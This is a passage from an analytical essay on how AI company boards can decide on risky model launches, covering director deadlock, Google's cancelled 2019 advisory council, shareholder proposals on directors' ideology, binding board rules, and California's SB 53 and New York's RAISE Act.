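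Most worryingly, directors who all think the chief executive is hiding test results might still keep him, because each camp would find a competent successor hard to replace when its own ideal candidate became available. Donaldson and colleagues give the example of Uber, which went several months without a chief executive in 2017 while its board of eight argued. Some people claimed that Travis Kalanick, a director and former chief executive, wanted a weak chief executive so that he could return.

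This theory is hard to test because boards meet in private. In a 2014 survey that the paper cites, 67% of directors reported that their board had been unable to decide some issues, but the boards could have had many reasons for that. The model also leaves out the main argument for mixing beliefs, which is that people with different backgrounds may notice different problems, so Donaldson and colleagues acknowledge that it could understate the benefits of diversity.

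### When the board can't agree on a launch

Deadlock in this model doesn't depend on what happens by default, because directors block proposals to keep policies that are easy to replace. But when a board is deciding about one launch and has more than two options, the default matters a lot.

On a board of seven, three directors might want to launch now, two might want a two-month delay, and two might want to wait a year while engineers rebuild the safeguards. No option would have the four votes it needs.

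| Default | Result if nobody compromises | Who has to give way to get a two-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| The company launches unless the board stops it | Immediate launch, although four directors wanted a delay | The two who want to wait a year |
| The company can't launch without the board's approval | No launch, although five directors would accept one within two months | At least two of the three who want to launch now |

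A two-month delay is the obvious compromise whether the company launches by default or needs the board's approval, but the default determines which directors lose if they refuse to compromise. If the company launches by default, the enthusiasts can let the cautious directors argue, because the launch goes ahead without an agreement. Requiring approval gives the cautious directors the same advantage. Launching by default therefore favors the enthusiasts even on a mixed board, however many seats each side holds.

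A board also can't easily undo a launch, especially of a model that anyone can download, but it can end a delay at its next meeting. In an extension of their model, Donaldson and colleagues find that long-serving directors on a mixed board can favour temporary policies, because these expire and leave the next decision open. They didn't study product launches, but their reasoning suggests that a mixed board would often settle on short delays and limited releases. This would work well when a few more weeks of testing can clarify a danger, but badly when the danger needs a year of expensive repairs, since the board might renew a short delay several times without ever ordering the work.

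### Google's external council

Google tried to bring together people with different beliefs in March 2019, when it announced a council of eight outsiders to consider difficult AI issues, such as facial recognition and fairness. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, promised "diverse perspectives to inform our work". The members included a privacy researcher, a philosopher, a former diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

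The council had no vote on any product, and Google did not have to follow its advice. MIT Technology Review reported that the council would meet four times a year and write reports giving feedback on projects.

On 1 April a group of employees published an open letter asking Google to remove James, whose views they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019), and thousands of employees signed it. Alessandro Acquisti, the privacy researcher, resigned from the council, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Some people also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran the drone company, because thousands of employees had earlier protested against Google's work on military drones. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

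The employees could argue that James's views were relevant because a council on fairness would consider how AI systems treat the groups she was accused of opposing. Her supporters could reply that a council without conservatives would miss objections that a large part of the public shares. The dispute was about social issues and gave little evidence of how members would have judged a dangerous model.

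The episode is weak evidence about company boards, because Google lost almost nothing by cancelling a body with no powers, and it couldn't have dismissed elected directors with a blog post. But it illustrates a drawback of mixing beliefs. A company has to find members whom people with opposed views will all tolerate, and staff can make a director's position very uncomfortable even if they can't outvote her.

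### Asking candidates what they believe

Another approach is to make companies disclose their directors' ideological views so that outsiders can judge the mix. In 2019, the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank, asked shareholders of Apple and Facebook to vote for each company to publish a chart of every board nominee's "skills, ideological perspectives, and experience". It argued that liberal groupthink in Silicon Valley was a risk for investors.

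Apple tried to keep the proposal off its ballot, mainly objecting that nobody had defined "ideological perspectives" or explained how a company could collect them from nominees and show them in a chart. The think tank replied that most middle-school civics students would understand the phrase. Staff at the SEC (2018), which regulates American stock markets, decided that the proposal was not so vague as to be misleading and that Apple could not omit it. Debate on the proposal then took up nearly all of the business portion of Apple's annual meeting, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Ideological Diversity Resolution Takes Over Apple’s Annual Investor Meeting* (2019).

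Facebook, as Meta was then called, told shareholders that the proposal was "unnecessary and not beneficial", as quoted in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Facebook Asked to Add Conservatives to Its Board of Directors* (2019). Facebook's *Form 8-K* (2019) records 57.9 million votes for the proposal and 5.61 billion against, or about 1% support. The think tank blamed Mark Zuckerberg's voting majority, but that explains only part of the defeat. Even if all the ten-vote shares held by him and other insiders went against the proposal, only about 3.5% of the remaining votes were in favour. Outside investors were willing to defy Zuckerberg on another issue at the same meeting, where 68% of their votes supported an independent chair, according to the New York City Comptroller (2019).

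Amazon's shareholders also rejected a proposal for more varied opinions on the board that May, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Amazon Rejects Diversity* (2019). A later, more specific proposal would have required nominees to list their political donations above $999 a year for ten years and their charitable donations above $1,999 a year for five. It won 1.01% of the vote, according to PRI's *Shareholder Proposal Requesting a Policy to Disclose Directors’ Political and Charitable Donations*. Anima, a fund manager that opposed it, thought Amazon's existing policies and oversight were sufficient.

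None of these proposals covered AI risk. A more useful disclosure would have each nominee state what kind of test result would make her vote to delay a model, and whether she has ever opposed a chief executive she admired. Her answers would make tacit screening more open and give her a reputation to protect. But candidates could say whatever is popular, and a director who has publicly committed to a threshold may be embarrassed to change her mind when the evidence changes. Some good candidates would also refuse to answer.

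### Rules that bind the next board

A company can instead set the rules before a dispute begins. Each rule below addresses a different way a promise can fail.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published selection criteria | Those who appoint directors quietly start choosing a different kind of person | Candidates learn which opinions to profess, and the criteria go out of date |
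| Long terms | Directors vote with their reappointment in mind | Mistaken directors stay for years |
| Removal only for cause | Owners dismiss directors for stopping a launch | Nobody can dismiss an honest director with terrible judgement |
| Deadlines for filling seats | A vacancy costs one side its majority | A rushed choice |
| Written triggers for stopping | Executives explain away a bad test result | The trigger stops a harmless system or misses a new danger |
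| The board's own access to test results | Executives report late or selectively | Directors need time, staff and expertise to use the results |

Published criteria do little if the company can rewrite them whenever it likes. In January 2026 Apple removed most references to diversity from its criteria for new directors, a year after promising to seek candidates who would add to it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Scales Back Diversity Language for Board Director Nominees* (2026). Changes to eligibility rules also helped empty Ben & Jerry's board. An AI company could make its criteria harder to change by requiring the consent of a party that doesn't answer to its executives, such as a trust or a state attorney general, though that party could also block a sensible update.

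Long terms protect directors from people who might decline to reappoint them. Governors of the US Federal Reserve, for example, have 14-year terms. If a company's nine directors serve staggered nine-year terms, with one seat falling vacant each year, a hostile owner needs five years to replace a majority, but so does a good owner who inherits five hopeless directors. Donaldson and colleagues add that directors who expect to stay long have more reason to obstruct. In their model, a mixed board never deadlocks if δ is below 1/(p × b). A shorter summary of their research, also called *Deadlock on the Board*, recommends shorter tenures and not giving shareholders full control of elections. Long terms therefore suit a board of moderately cautious people better than one with two determined camps.

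Removal only for cause protects directors against retaliation, since "cause" usually means misconduct and not an unpopular vote. Whether that protection is justified depends on how often the directors are right. For example, if owners want to remove directors for blocking a launch, removal might do harm of 100 if the directors were right, while keeping them might lose a benefit of 40 if they were wrong. With these invented figures, protection is justified if the chance that they were right is above 29%, so even a board that is usually wrong can deserve it. But if mistaken directors would block four harmless launches before their terms ended, while good ones would stop only the one dangerous launch, that chance has to be above 62%. Entrenchment is therefore a much bigger danger when terms are long, because mistaken directors have time to block more launches.

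A compromise would let shareholders remove directors without cause, but only after six months' notice and a published explanation. The directors' decision to block a launch would then stand while the temptation to launch was strongest, and shareholders could still remove a foolish board within a year. Executives could respond by delaying the launch until the directors left, so this arrangement gives time for more tests but can't enforce a permanent refusal.

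Deadlines for filling board seats matter because an empty seat can be as useful to executives as a friendly director, as the vacancy on Anthropic's board suggests. A deadline needs a consequence, so the company could name a substitute in advance who takes the seat after 90 days and leaves once the permanent director arrives. The substitute might know little about current models but would at least preserve the intended majority.

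Written triggers reduce the board's reliance on anyone's beliefs more than the other rules do, because the decision depends on a test result. But, as Rogoff warned about central banks, nobody can write a rule for every case. One solution is for a trigger to change the default and leave the final decision to the board. For instance, a company could promise that if novices with access to a model complete twice as many steps of a laboratory task as novices without it, the model can't go on sale unless a majority of the board approves. Directors could still release it if the test was faulty, but they would have to vote for it by name, and silence or a tie would no longer be enough. Executives would then have more reason to weaken the test, so someone else should control changes to it.

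The other rules are more useful if the board receives test results directly, since a trigger has no effect if nobody reports the number that sets it off. The company could require its testers to send results to directors and executives at the same time. This would cost little money, but it would take some of the directors' time and require at least one of them to understand the reports. Executives might also discourage tests that could embarrass them, so directors would need the power to order tests themselves.

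### State laws on published frameworks

All these rules depend on people inside the company, or its owners, to follow them. Two American states have started to enforce some safety promises from outside, through laws that apply to companies that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
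| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue for the penalty | The state's attorney general | The state's attorney general |

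SB 53 turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do about the risk. The law defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of damage. If the company ignores its own framework, California can fine it. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

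Neither law sets a limit on acceptable risk or gives an official the power to stop a release. A company can also weaken its framework, though in California it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This helps outsiders judge whether the company is applying what it has learned or letting its standards slip, but it doesn't prevent either. New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill that would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor negotiated it down to a version much closer to California's law.

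The fines are small. In the earlier example, executives could save $1 billion by breaking their promise about biological weapons. A $1 million fine would reduce that saving by 0.1%, and fines for a hundred separate violations would reduce it by only 10%. The publicity is probably the larger penalty. If a state sued an AI company for breaking its own safety rules, customers, investors and staff would no longer have to work out for themselves whether it had, and executives would find it harder to call the matter a difference of interpretation.

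This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is hard to violate. They can also keep the promises the state enforces separate from the ones they advertise. Anthropic, for instance, published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Outsiders relying on the law have to check which promises it covers.

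SB 53 may do more to inform directors than to punish developers. It protects employees who work on catastrophic risks against retaliation for reporting a serious danger, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. The company must share reports from that channel with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone a report accuses. If OpenAI's directors had received such reports in 2023, they might have depended less on Mira Murati's screenshots. But quarterly reports may come too late during a launch, and the channel works only if an employee recognises the danger.

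Both laws also depend on federal politics. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy, and Congress can replace state rules with weaker or stronger national ones.

### Making safety committees compulsory

Fan and Nguyen proposed a different kind of law in 2025, before either state had acted. It would change state corporate law to require every AI start-up's board to have a safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. The committee would keep up with the risks, recommend a compliance system to the full board, and require regular audits.

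Fan and Nguyen base their safety committee on the audit, executive pay and nomination committees that listed American companies already have. They concede that it would cost start-ups money they need for building models, but consider the danger serious enough to justify it. If the committee were compulsory, a founder couldn't merge it into another one when it became inconvenient, and a company that wanted one wouldn't have to worry that rivals were saving money by doing without.

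The proposal is weaker on the committee's powers. The committee would recommend and audit, but the duties Fan and Nguyen list don't include halting a release, which OpenAI's committee can already do. A listed company's audit committee can at least hire and dismiss the outside auditor. A safety committee with the same authority over outside testers would be much harder to mislead.

It also matters who compiles the list of candidates, because whoever does would be screening directors for the whole industry. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, which represents investors in start-ups, might publish one on its website. Investors have a financial interest in quick releases, so a university or a public agency would be a better choice.

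A company could also avoid the law by reincorporating in another state, because the law of the state where a US company is incorporated generally governs its board. If only Delaware required a safety committee, the founders least willing to have one would have the most reason to leave. SB 53 is harder to avoid this way because it regulates developers of powerful models wherever they are incorporated.

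A more basic objection is that boards should not be the main safeguard. Directors work part-time for one company. Shareholders elect most of them, and the people a catastrophe would kill have no vote. Even an excellent board committee can't stop a rival's launch. A public regulator with its own testers could apply one standard to every developer in the country, and voters could remove the politicians who appointed it.

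That objection is persuasive about where the strongest power should eventually lie, but boards still matter in the meantime. Neither California nor New York has created a regulator that can stop a release. A regulator would also have to rely on companies for much of its information, and would probably learn late about dangers that arise inside a company before any release, as they did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Directors with access to test results could ask about such dangers sooner.
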